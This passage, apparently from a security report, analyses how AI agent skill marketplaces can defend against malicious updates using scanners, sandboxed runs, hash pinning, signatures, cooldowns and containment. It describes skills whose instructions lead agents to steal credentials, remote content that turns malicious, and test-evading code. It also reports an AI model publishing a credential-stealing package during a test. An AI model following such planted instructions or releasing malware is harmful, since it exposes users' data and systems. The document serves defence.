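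Next, the reviewer checks permissions by working out from the files what each version can do, since the declared list may be misleading. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) finds that a marketplace can estimate this when a skill is submitted, without running it. Its hypothetical example is a skill that reads a local report, retrieves an access token and sends the report to an outside service. A skill that can both access credentials and send data out deserves a closer look, but many legitimate skills need to do both. If version 50 needed neither and version 51 needs both, the publisher should be able to explain why.

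The reviewer can then test whether the new behaviour still fits the skill's description. A skill for deploying software may need to read cloud credentials, but a recipe finder doesn't. Running the update on an isolated machine with fake credentials shows which files the agent opens and where it sends data.

Finally, a person examines any changes still in doubt. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's text before anyone uses the skill and sends high-scoring skills to human review. The detector looks for attacks in the text, so a marketplace would need another check for malicious behaviour that exists only in a bundled script.

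### An experiment with malicious updates

Badhe and Tiwari built the same principle into SkillSec-Eval, where every update has to pass admission again. They first tested how well different checks kept malicious new skills out of a repository.

| Admission check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both together | 7.9% | 20.0% |

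The rules looked for invalid signatures, altered files and known dangerous patterns. The language model checked whether a skill's instructions matched its description and permissions. Combining them helped because the rules could catch tampering and the model could catch deception in a properly signed skill, such as a rug pull by the real publisher.

Badhe and Tiwari tested five kinds of malicious update: added permissions, malicious instructions, replaced tools, compromised dependencies and impersonation of the publisher. Every malicious update passed without a review. When the system reviewed updates, it caught 92.5% of the malicious ones but also rejected 37% of the harmless ones.

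This review did much less than the full process described above. It verified the publisher, restricted which software packages a skill could import, and measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed. To measure this, it converted the old and new instructions into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the distance between them. It didn't run the updates in isolation or have a person review them.

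Distance is a crude measure of danger because an honest publisher may move a skill's text a long way by reorganising it, while an attacker may need to add only a sentence. Badhe and Tiwari found that harmless rewriting often triggered the alarm and that some subtle malicious instructions stayed below the threshold. A better comparison might therefore reduce the 37% considerably.

The 92.5% figure may also overstate how well the review defends against rug pulls. One of the five attacks was impersonation, which an identity check can catch, but a publisher who turns malicious doesn't need to impersonate anyone. Badhe and Tiwari don't report how many updates they tested or the results for each attack. Their study also doesn't cover long repository histories, so it doesn't show how the review would handle an attacker who spread a malicious change over months of small edits.

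### Ten malicious updates among 10,000

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 updates, of which 10 are malicious. A review with these error rates would catch about 9 of the 10, but it would also reject 37% of the 9,990 harmless updates. That is about 3,700 false alarms, so only about one rejected update in 400 would be malicious.

Clearing the alarms at ten minutes each would take a person about 620 hours. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, a reviewer might start approving updates without checking them.

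The review would still make the updates that pass safer. About 6,300 would pass, including fewer than one malicious update on average, so the chance that any one of them is malicious would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,400. The review would also delay honest publishers. If errors were independent, a publisher who released four harmless updates would have a 16% chance of getting all four through without a false alarm.

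The assumed rate of one malicious update per 1,000 is illustrative. If the true rate were one in 10,000, only about one alarm in 4,000 would be real.

### How often skills change

The workload also depends on how often publishers change their skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits on GitHub, and found that 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one and only 6.0% came after more than a month.

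These figures cover only skills that were edited repeatedly, so they don't mean that most skills change every week. Huang and colleagues included only repositories with more than three stars and more than three pushes (uploads of new commits) between September 2025 and April 2026. They then kept only skills with more than three commits, which excluded any skill that was published once and never edited. They started with 296,051 candidate files and ended up with 84,200 skills.

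Even in this active group, 58.5% of the skills had fewer than five changes after their creation, while 4% had more than 20. Skills with more changes contribute more intervals to the 83.1% figure. The skill format was only about six months old when the collection period ended, which left little time for long gaps between changes. The figure is therefore better evidence that changes come in bursts than that a typical installed skill needs a weekly review.

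Not every commit is a release, either. A publisher may commit ten changes in an afternoon and publish the result once. A marketplace could review those changes together when the publisher has finished, but this would delay urgent repairs unless they went to the front of the queue.

Reviewers would mostly be reading prose. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at 5,628 frequently edited skills and found that 86.0% of component changes affected instructions, background knowledge or descriptive information. Only 14.6% of the full set of skills included scripts. Reviewers who looked only for malicious code would miss the part of a skill that publishers edit most.

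Comparing scan results before and after an update may not help much. Huang and colleagues checked 876 commits intended to improve security. The number of serious warnings from Cisco's scanner fell after 15.2% of them, rose after 12.5% and stayed the same after the rest. Either many of the repairs were ineffective or the scanner didn't measure what the developers had repaired.

### How marketplace scanners perform

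*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Marketplaces already use four of the detectors, and the other two come from the wider community.

The best tool overall was skill-vetter, a community tool, which in its strongest configuration missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best of the marketplace tools, missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of malicious ones. That figure excludes skills it marked "suspicious" rather than "malicious", and ClawHub also uses detectors from NVIDIA and Tencent. Still, a pass from its own engine is very weak evidence that a skill is safe.

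NVIDIA's detector, by contrast, warns about too many skills. Yang and colleagues collected its reports on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Users who see that warning on nearly half the skills they consider have little reason to take it seriously.

Many false alarms came from treating a sensitive action as malicious without considering its purpose. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues traced. For example, a detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in.

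Detectors that use language models often identified the malicious material in the attacks they missed but failed to block it. This happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models. In 92 cases, the tool dismissed malicious instructions because the package contained no executable code, although an agent can follow written instructions without code. Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompt to address such mistakes, and its average accuracy score improved in eight of nine tests.

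Some detectors also give different verdicts on the same skill. Tencent's detector did so for 64.3% of the skills in one real-world collection across three runs with the same settings. A marketplace therefore shouldn't allow unlimited fresh attempts. If each review had an independent 92.5% chance of catching a malicious update, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 54% chance of getting through at least once. If the marketplace kept earlier rejections on file, reviewers could treat repeated attempts as a warning sign.

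Scanners also disagree with each other. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) assembled 238,180 skills and found that marketplace scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of those they checked. Of the 27,111 skills scanned by all five tools, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool and only 33 by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then compared a sample of flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them, and only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Checking the surrounding project could therefore rule out many false alarms, but it could also miss a well-prepared impostor. The fake Paperclip skills came with a copy of the real project's code, so they would have matched their surroundings.

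Detection rates depend heavily on the attacks in the test. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The strongest detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in written instructions. Two accounts had published 81% of the real-world malicious samples Guo and colleagues collected. Testing on those samples alone changed the detection rate of VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, by 66 percentage points and moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

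### Disguised skills and isolated runs

An attacker can also disguise a malicious skill. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillCloak, a system that changes a skill's appearance but preserves its behaviour, and tests it on 1,613 real malicious skills. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that one of SkillCloak's two methods got past every scanner more than 90% of the time.

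In a separate test on real-world skills, the detection rate of the rule-based mode of Cisco's scanner fell from 98.6% to about 10% when the researchers disguised the skills. The 98.6% figure is uncertain, since Yang and colleagues found that the same mode caught only 36.1% of the malicious skills in their collection. Both results are reasons not to rely on such a scanner to approve updates.

The researchers also built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in isolation and tracks sensitive data. When the agent tries to read a password, the system supplies a labelled marker instead. It follows the marker through files, programs and the model's own text, and raises an alarm if the data would be sent to an unapproved destination. It also watches for unauthorised changes to files and for programs from untrusted sources.

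SkillDetonate caught about 97% of attacks in a controlled test and 87% of real-world ones, with little difference between plain and disguised versions. It wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless skills (2%), so few that the true rate could be noticeably higher. A test took 153 seconds on average, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner.

The table applies these error rates to 10,000 updates, 10 of them malicious. The tests used different samples, and all but SkillSec-Eval's examined whole skills instead of updates, so the table is more reliable for seeing the effect of false alarms than for ranking the tools.

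| Check | Malicious updates caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSec-Eval's update review | 9.3 | 3,696 | 1 in 400 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 9.5 | 1,778 | 1 in 190 |
| skill-vetter | 9.3 | 629 | 1 in 69 |
| SkillDetonate, using its real-world detection rate | 8.7 | 200 | 1 in 24 |
| ClawHub's own engine | 0.7 | 0 | All |

A marketplace could reduce the human workload by running SkillSec-Eval's review first and then testing everything it flags with SkillDetonate. If the two checks make independent errors, about 74 false alarms and 8 malicious updates would remain, which a person could examine in about 14 hours at ten minutes each. SkillDetonate's isolated runs would need about 160 hours of computer time, which a marketplace could spread across many machines. About two of the ten malicious updates would still get through.

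Running a skill in isolation reveals only what the agent does during the test. In most of SkillDetonate's real-world misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Other missed attacks needed an outside server or an account that the test environment lacked. An attacker can also design a skill to behave harmlessly while being tested, and *Cloak and Detonate* concludes that no test of this kind is guaranteed to trigger every hidden behaviour.

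The paper suggests using ordinary scanners as a lightweight first filter. It also suggests recording a hash of the files at the time of the scan and checking it before each run, so that an agent won't use files that have changed since they were approved. Approval would then lapse whenever the files change, but the check would also stop legitimate skills that update themselves, and it can't detect an attack that was already in the approved files.

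### When the content changes after the review

Even a flawless review of a package can fail to protect the user if the package contains a live reference, and AIR's demonstration exploited this gap. Li and colleagues call such a skill a pointer and argue that checking it establishes nothing about what it will lead to later. They report that the 17,822 skills in AIR's count of untrusted instruction sources had 6.7 million installations in total.

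An isolated run doesn't reveal the attack while the page is still harmless, because the page gives the agent nothing malicious to do. Scanners that only read files can also miss fetched content. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner doesn't examine code fetched from the network, or content that a skill manager fetches during installation and loads as instructions in later sessions.

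A registry can correctly find a skill clean and still leave the user exposed. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) looked at skills that had passed a registry's checks even though their documentation told agents to download and run outside code. Excluding one dominant publisher, it found 152 such skills from 93 publishers, fetching code from 48 web domains. Whoever controls one of those domains can change the code after the skill has passed. The paper's argument holds even if the scanners missed no attacks, and honest installers often fetch code this way.

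Sometimes the marketplace listing itself works like a live reference. If a marketplace reviews one copy of a skill and sends users elsewhere for another, it hasn't reviewed what they install. Holzbauer and colleagues found that skills.sh sent users to GitHub for the files instead of distributing its own copies. Across skills.sh and another marketplace, they identified 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. They reserved the account names to prevent this and warned the platforms.

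### Banning, freezing and rescanning outside content

The strictest reply is to ban skills that take instructions or code from outside sources, as Anthropic's directory already does for behavioural instructions. A marketplace can apply this rule without judging the publisher's intentions, but the rule would exclude legitimate skills that rely on current documentation or standard installers.

Instructions are also hard to separate from data. A weather skill has to fetch today's forecast, and an agent might treat text hidden in that forecast as an instruction. Money-radar's product list was arguably data, yet it shaped the advice users received.

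Freezing the outside content is less restrictive. The marketplace would fetch it during the review, store it with the skill under one hash, and have agents use the stored copy. To change what agents read, the publisher would have to submit a new version for review. AIR could still have replaced its page, but agents would have kept reading the original. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend unchangeable snapshots of skills for similar reasons.

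For documentation and software packages, this is the strongest of the replies because the agent uses exactly what the reviewer examined. The marketplace would also have to freeze anything that the stored content links to or installs, or the agent could still use material that no one reviewed. Stored documentation can go out of date, and stored software may lack security fixes until someone approves a new copy. Freezing can't work for forecasts, prices or other information that is useful only when current.

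A marketplace can keep rescanning content that has to stay live. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill analyzing the surrounding project, or about a fifth of a cent when they reused stored results. At those prices, checking 10,000 skills would cost $21 to $97. They suggest scanning mainly what has changed and giving priority to new and widely installed skills.

Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than timing. With one scan a day, a page that turned malicious at a random moment would go unexamined for 12 hours on average, and an agent could follow its instructions during that time. A server can also show a scanner one page and users another. Repeated scans would produce false alarms, because many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new date or advertisement. Even when a scan finds a malicious change, removing the skill from the marketplace doesn't remove the installed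 copies, which continue to follow the link.

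## The view that users should run fixed, aged versions

A malicious update doesn't affect a machine that stays on an earlier version. Users could fix each installation to one exact version (called pinning) and move to a newer one only after it has been public for a while. The publisher then can't change what existing users run, and researchers have time to find a malicious update before most people install it. Trail of Bits recommends pinning skills and controlling who can introduce or update them, as careful companies already do with other software.

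Pinning also makes an attack less profitable. In the earlier example, an attack had to reach more than 50,000 machines to pay off. If the skill is on 100,000 machines but 60% of them stay on the old version, the attack reaches only 40,000.

As the Paperclip case showed, though, an old version can't protect someone who first installs a skill after it has turned malicious.

### How a hash check catches an edited skill

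A pin works best when it identifies content by its hash, a short code computed from the file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file that matches the code of a given one. A lock file, kept by the user, lists the source and hash of each approved item.

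Suppose a user approves a skill called invoice-reader, which contains instructions and one script. The installer computes their hashes and writes them in the lock file. A month later, the publisher edits one sentence of the instructions so that the agent sends each invoice summary to an outside address instead of saving it, but leaves the version number at 1.2. When the installer fetches the skill again, it hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the lock file. The values here are invented and shortened.

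| Item | Hash in the lock file | Hash of what arrived | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 4f9a…c1 | b27e…08 | No |
| totals.py | 91d3…5e | 91d3…5e | Yes |
| Whole folder | 6ac0…f7 | e815…3b | No |

The installer should now stop and keep the old copy. It computes the last hash from the names and hashes of all the files, so that hash also changes if the publisher adds a file. The Paperclip operator's 11 July change added an installation guide, and a program that checked only the files already on its list would have missed it.

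A failed check shows that the content has changed, but correcting a spelling mistake would also make the check fail. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the new version.

A version label is a poor substitute for a hash because the publisher can attach it to different content. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* warns that teams who install agent plugins from a shared repository in Git, the system most programmers use to store and track versions of their code, have no guarantee that today's content is the same as yesterday's. Crosley's *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026, attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, a component for running a popular security scanner. Anyone who requested one of those versions by its label could receive the attackers' content, but requesting the original hash prevented this.

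### Plugin4Shell and the pins that agents did not check

AIR, the company behind the brand-landingpage demonstration, reported on 17 September 2026 that four widely used coding agents accepted pins but did not check that the installed code matched them. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

Plugin marketplaces often pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character code for one exact snapshot of a Git repository. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git also has movable labels called branches, and that someone can give a branch the same name as a commit hash. When three of the agents requested the pinned snapshot, Git could give them whatever the branch pointed to, and the agent would then report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar weakness at a different step. A short fix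 has the agent check which snapshot it fetched and stop if that differs from the pin.

An attacker must control the plugin's repository to use the flaw, and a publisher carrying out a rug pull already does. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR on how the attack could reach people who already had the plugin. When a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, agents that update automatically fetch the code again, and the attacker can substitute other code at that moment without the user clicking on anything.

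The repository's host must also allow branch names that look like hashes. GitHub rejects them, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers accept them. This probably excludes a large share of plugins, since so many are on GitHub.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' pages on 27 September.

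| Agent | Response | What the company's own pages confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The change log lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry about checking the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the product | Google moved consumer users to another agent in June |

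GitHub replied that its platform blocks names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The block therefore protects Copilot users only when their plugins come from GitHub.

OpenAI's change log is good evidence that the check was missing from Codex. For Claude Code, the link between version 2.1.179 and the flaw depends on AIR's account, including its statement that Anthropic confirmed the fix. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents but did not report that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. AIR also sells products that it says were unaffected.

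A marketplace can't enforce a pinned version by itself, because the agent fetches the code on the user's machine. Anthropic's community marketplace pinned every plugin to an exact version, but this protected Claude Code users only if their copy of Claude Code checked the downloaded plugin against the pin.

### What a signature proves

A lock file lets users notice a change but doesn't show who made it. Digital signatures can help with that. The publisher signs the hash of a new version with a private key and makes the matching public key available. The user's software can then confirm that someone with the private key approved exactly those files.

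This stops an outsider who tampers with a download or releases a version without the key, but not anyone who has the key, whether the original publisher, a buyer or an intruder who stole it.

Other proofs of origin have the same limit. After an incident with 15 compromised plugins, JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, told users that its Verified Vendor Badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. Users can't tell from the badge what a plugin does.

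The Paperclip operator also used an authenticated channel to publish the second fake package. According to Zenity Labs, an automated GitHub workflow proved its identity to PyPI, then published a file that the operator had uploaded by hand instead of building the package from the harmless public source code. PyPI could establish which project had sent the package, but the identity check did not compare the package with the code that a reviewer would have read.

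### Asking for consent again: the ETDI proposal

An agent can also use signatures and hashes to decide when to ask for permission again. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposes such a system, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, for MCP tool servers. It would add a version, a list of permissions and the provider's signature to a tool's definition, which includes the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs.

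The agent's software would check a definition in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number matches the approved one, it compares the hashes. A difference means that someone changed the content without changing the number, so it asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve it.
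5. It stores the version, hash and permissions that the user approved.

Applied to skills, the third step would catch the edited invoice-reader, whose publisher left the version number alone.

ETDI is less effective for a tool that runs on the provider's server. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information after its provider alters the server. They suggest including a hash of the tool's interface in the signed definition. But a provider could add the search without changing the interface or the signed definition, so every hash would still match. The method should work better for skills than for the tools it was designed for, because a skill's files are on the user's machine, where software can hash all of them. Those hashes would not cover content that the skill fetches from elsewhere.

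Bhatt and colleagues released code to show that ETDI was feasible, but there is no clear public sign that a major agent has adopted it. In their 2026 list of MCP threats, Shen, Toyoda and Leung still counted the lack of mandatory integrity checks as a weakness, so the protocol evidently did not require ETDI by then.

Asking users to approve a skill again after every change could also wear them out. Someone with 20 skills that each change once a week would face 20 requests a week and might soon stop reading them. Software can make the requests more useful by showing only the sentences and permissions that changed. It can also keep running the old version until the user responds, so ignoring a request is safe and doesn't interrupt work.

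### Cooldowns and gradual release

A cooldown is a waiting period before a newly published version may be installed. With a seven-day cooldown, software that checks for updates on 20 July would install the newest version published by 13 July. The user doesn't have to judge the content, because the wait is meant to give someone else time to do so.

The cooldown, or waiting period before a new version is installed, has to restart whenever a skill's content changes. Such changes are hard to track because the skill format doesn't require a version number and some marketplaces send users straight to a Git repository for the files. Git commit dates are unreliable because authors can set them to any date. A reliable cooldown therefore needs a marketplace or installer that records when it first received the content matching each hash and keeps the previous version available during the wait.

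Package managers, which install ordinary software components, have begun to offer cooldowns. In September 2025, the JavaScript package manager pnpm added a minimum release age setting, which was off by default. Agents, however, have tended towards faster updating. Help Net Security quotes AIR as saying that background updating is the default in Claude Code and Codex. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default in Claude Code applies only to Anthropic's official marketplaces.

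Gradual release also slows an update down. The marketplace sends the new version to a small share of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to more. The table compares the two methods for a malicious update to a skill on 100,000 machines that all update automatically. In the gradual release, 1% of machines get the update immediately, 10% have it after two days, and all have it after seven.

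| Time until someone exposes the attack | No delay | Seven-day cooldown | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100,000 machines | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 22 days | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

These figures assume that the marketplace withdraws the update as soon as someone exposes it, and that exposing it takes the same time under every method. The second assumption may be wrong if nobody notices an attack until people use the skill. The marketplace would have to control a gradual release, because a malicious publisher would choose to reach everyone at once.

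### A seven-day wait in the Paperclip campaign

The operator of the Paperclip campaign released malicious content through PyPI and skills.sh in the same month, which allows a rough comparison. Times are also known for two other recent cases, the hijacked Cline release and a package that an AI model published.

Trent (2026) describes the second of these in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a security test that had accidentally been left connected to the internet. PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

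| Malicious release | How long until someone acted | Situation after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Browser Use package on PyPI | Reported in under two hours | A public warning had been available for almost the whole week |
| Fake Paperclip package on PyPI | Reported within the hour | The same |
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Removed after about an hour | The package was gone |
| Unauthorised Cline release | Replaced after about eight hours | A clean version had taken its place |
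| Fake Paperclip skills on skills.sh | Removed after 22 days | The skills were still listed, with no public warning |

A seven-day cooldown would probably have protected users from all the packages, but it would have protected them much less from the skills. The 11 July version would have become available on 18 July and stayed available until 2 August, so the cooldown would have cut exposure from 22 days to 15. Users would have needed a cooldown longer than 22 days to avoid the attack entirely.

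Even for the packages, waiting alone was not enough. PyPI recorded downloads of the fake Browser Use package until 26 July, 13 days after its release. A cooldown would have ended on 20 July, when the package may still have been available. Zenity Labs notes that OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, had listed it since the first day. An installer that checked OSV at the end of the wait would have refused the package, but one that only counted the days might have installed it.

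Waiting to install a release helps only if someone examines it in the meantime. PyPI had Amazon's automated scanner and at least one volunteer researcher examining new packages within hours. Marketplace scanners examine skills too, but Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past all three scanners connected to skills.sh, so whoever examines a release must also be able to recognise an attack. Five releases are too few to establish how quickly people find malicious packages or skills in general, and the table omits cases that nobody has discovered.

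### Security fixes that arrive late

Many updates repair flaws, and a cooldown delays those repairs too. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* covers two sets of serious flaws in web software, both of which developers fixed on 21 October 2026. On 26 October, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed the first set as exploited, and it listed the second the next day. Anyone observing a seven-day cooldown would still have been running the vulnerable versions. Hacktron adds that attempts to exploit the first set were widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer.

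Staying on an old version indefinitely is more dangerous than waiting a week to update. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Webshell Campaign Targets WordPress Through WooCommerce Bug* describes a critical flaw in a plugin for online shops. The developer fixed it on 20 February, and attacks were heaviest between 4 and 17 June, more than three months later. Updating a week late would have made little difference, but shops that had pinned the old version and forgotten about it remained vulnerable.

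Whether a cooldown is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater. If a malicious update and an unrepaired flaw would do equal harm, waiting reduces the overall risk when

m·s > f·e

Here m is the chance that an update is malicious, and s is the chance that someone exposes a malicious update during the wait. The chance that an update fixes a serious flaw is f, and e is the chance that attackers exploit that flaw on the user's machine during the wait. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious and s is 60%, while one in 100 fixes a serious flaw and e is 2%. Waiting then prevents six compromises per 10,000 updates and causes two. If s falls to 10%, waiting prevents one and still causes two.

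For most skills, e is probably low, because a skill is usually a set of instructions on one person's computer, whereas a web server accepts requests from anyone on the internet. But s may also be low, as the Paperclip skills suggest.

Urgent repairs could skip the wait. The publisher can't decide which repairs are urgent, because an attacker would call the malicious update a critical fix. An independent reviewer or a public vulnerability database could confirm the claim, but only if the developer admits the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the company behind OpenCode, a coding agent, repaired a critical flaw on 28 September without an advisory or an entry in the standard public catalogue. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 19 October. A user with a seven-day cooldown would have had the repair by 5 October without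 knowing that it mattered. A user who stayed on a pinned version until a warning appeared would have remained vulnerable for at least three weeks after the repair.

### If everyone waits

If nobody installs an update in its first week, perhaps nobody will find out what is wrong with it, and the attack will happen a week later. This worry is strongest for harm that appears only in ordinary use. A skill that started giving biased financial advice, for example, might look normal to a scanner.

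But researchers and an automated scanner, not users, found the malicious Paperclip releases, and both can start work as soon as a version appears, even if every user waits. An attacker could write an update that stays inactive until the cooldown ends, but the malicious content would be in the files all week, where a reviewer might find it.

Early testers take on some of the risk. One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package was a security company's scanner. Trent reports that the malicious code stole credentials from the scanner, and that these gave access to other systems. Machines that try new versions first should therefore hold no real credentials. A marketplace that uses gradual release also has to choose the first 1% of users carefully, ideally from volunteers who know they are testing.

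### Content outside the hash

A hash covers only the files it was computed from, so it can't be used to detect changes to remote content that those files link to. When the Paperclip operator replaced the program on the remote server, no skill's hash would have changed and no cooldown would have restarted.

eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration of the same weakness by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. On 25 June, the team showed that Claude Code, while following routine set-up steps in a repository that looked clean, could fetch and run harmful code stored elsewhere. The code gave the team remote control of the computer. Pinning the repository to its exact hash would have preserved those set-up steps along with everything else.

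Supporters of pinning can reply that the lock file should also record a hash for outside content, such as a program the skill downloads, and that the agent should refuse anything that doesn't match. Like freezing outside content, hashing can't work for information that has to stay current.

### Going back to an old version

An old version with a known flaw still has the right hash and a valid signature. Someone who controls the download source, but not the publisher's key, could offer it to new users as if it were current. A lock file protects people who already have a later version because it records the hash they approved, but a new user has no earlier approval to check the old version against.

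Software can remember the highest version it has seen and refuse anything older. ETDI recognises an older version, then allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on policy. For skills, the marketplace would have to record the order of versions, since authors don't have to number them.

A strict ban on older versions would be a problem if version 51 turned out to be malicious, because users would want to return to version 50 immediately. But if version 51 also repaired a serious flaw in version 50, neither version is safe, and users have to stop using the skill until someone they trust publishes a clean version with the repair.

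## The view that some attacks will succeed and must be contained and recalled

Some malicious updates will get past every defence described so far. SkillSec-Eval's review missed 7.5% of malicious updates, and a cooldown ends on schedule whether or not anyone has found the attack. Marketplaces and the makers of agent software can prepare for these failures with containment and recall. Containment limits what an installed skill can read, run or send, whatever its files contain. Recall stops copies people have already installed and helps them repair the damage.

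### CertiK's test on ClawHub

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues for containment from a test that HackerNoon dates to 16 March 2026. CertiK, a security firm known for its work on blockchain software, wrote a web-search skill with a deliberate flaw. The skill appeared to load a formatting component from its own folder, but a reply from a server CertiK controlled could make it load other code instead. The package contained no malicious payload for a scanner to find.

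OpenClaw's own review marked the skill as suspicious. VirusTotal had not finished its scan, which could take hours or days, and ClawHub let people install skills before a scan finished. CertiK installed the skill without seeing a meaningful warning, then asked the agent to use it through Telegram. The server's reply opened the calculator on the host computer, a harmless stand-in for any command an attacker might choose.

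This was one skill on one test machine, so it doesn't show how often such skills get through. ClawHub has closed much of the gap by blocking installation until its checks pass, although users can still force some skills to install while their scans are pending. CertiK's wider argument doesn't depend on that gap. A skill can do exactly what its description promises and still contain a flaw that lets someone else take control. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns users that an audit can't guarantee a release is free of risk.

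CertiK compares skills to phone apps. Apple reviews apps before it lists them, but it also relies on the phone's operating system to confine each app. CertiK wants agent software to run third-party skills in isolation by default and to enforce separate permissions for each one. OpenClaw had a sandbox, but it was optional. CertiK offers its own skill scanner, so it had little commercial reason to play down scanning.

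*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to MCP tool servers. For each attack, including rug pulls, it names the earliest layer of the system that could prevent the attack and a second layer that should contain it if the first fails. It finds that existing defences mostly protect individual tools and give weaker protection to the host program, even though the host is the last place where software can check a model's decision before a tool carries it out.

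### What isolation would have hidden in the Paperclip case

An isolated skill runs in a restricted environment, such as a container, with only the files and connections the host program provides. The agent's own tools must run there too. Otherwise, a skill whose script couldn't read a password file could instruct the agent to read it.

Zenity Labs lists 127 places that the Paperclip campaign's credential stealer checked on a Mac or Unix machine, 71 under the user's home folder and 56 under the current project's folder. An environment containing only the project folder would have hidden the first 71, including the usual locations of login keys and cloud credentials. The stealer could still have read the other 56, including the settings files where developers often keep passwords.

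Limits on network access could have protected those as well. A host program that allowed connections only to approved domains would have blocked both the download of the stealer and the transfer of stolen files, unless the user had approved the look-alike domain.

Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill posing as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware that encrypted the user's files. A GIF converter needs access to one folder and doesn't need the internet. If the skill had been restricted to that access, it couldn't have downloaded the ransomware, and any ransomware hidden in the skill itself could have encrypted only that folder.

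Network limits are much less useful if the attacker controls a domain the skill has a plausible reason to contact. Money-radar fetched its product list from its publisher's website, which any sensible list of permitted domains for that skill would have included. Even a very secure container would not have stopped the skill from giving biased advice.

Isolation can also fail. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* found sandboxing gaps in several parts of OpenClaw, because each part used its own code to check boundaries. It also lists disabled sandboxes among users' setup mistakes. Logging is a poor substitute for isolation. Li and colleagues report that Mitiga Labs, another security company, built a test skill that copied out a developer's whole codebase in four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

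### Permissions that an update can't widen

A permission system would give each skill its own list of allowed files, tools and domains, and the host program would refuse everything else. It could then apply a simple rule to updates. If P₅₀ is the set of permissions the user approved for version 50, version 51 may install automatically only if

P₅₁ ⊆ P₅₀

which means that every permission in the new set was already in the old one. Suppose invoice-reader may read one folder and write to another. An update that also wants to contact an outside address fails the test, so the host keeps running the old version until the user agrees to the new permission. An update that only rewords the instructions passes without a question.

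This rule should produce far fewer requests than asking after every change, which should reduce the approval fatigue that Li and colleagues say undermined Android's early permission system. They suggest a related compromise in which the host asks again only if an update changes the skill's content by more than a set amount.

A patient attacker can get around the permission rule by designing the harmless version to need broad access. If version 1 of a backup skill has a good reason to read every file and contact an outside server, version 51 can steal those files without needing new permissions. So checking whether the first version needs its permissions matters as much as checking permissions added later.

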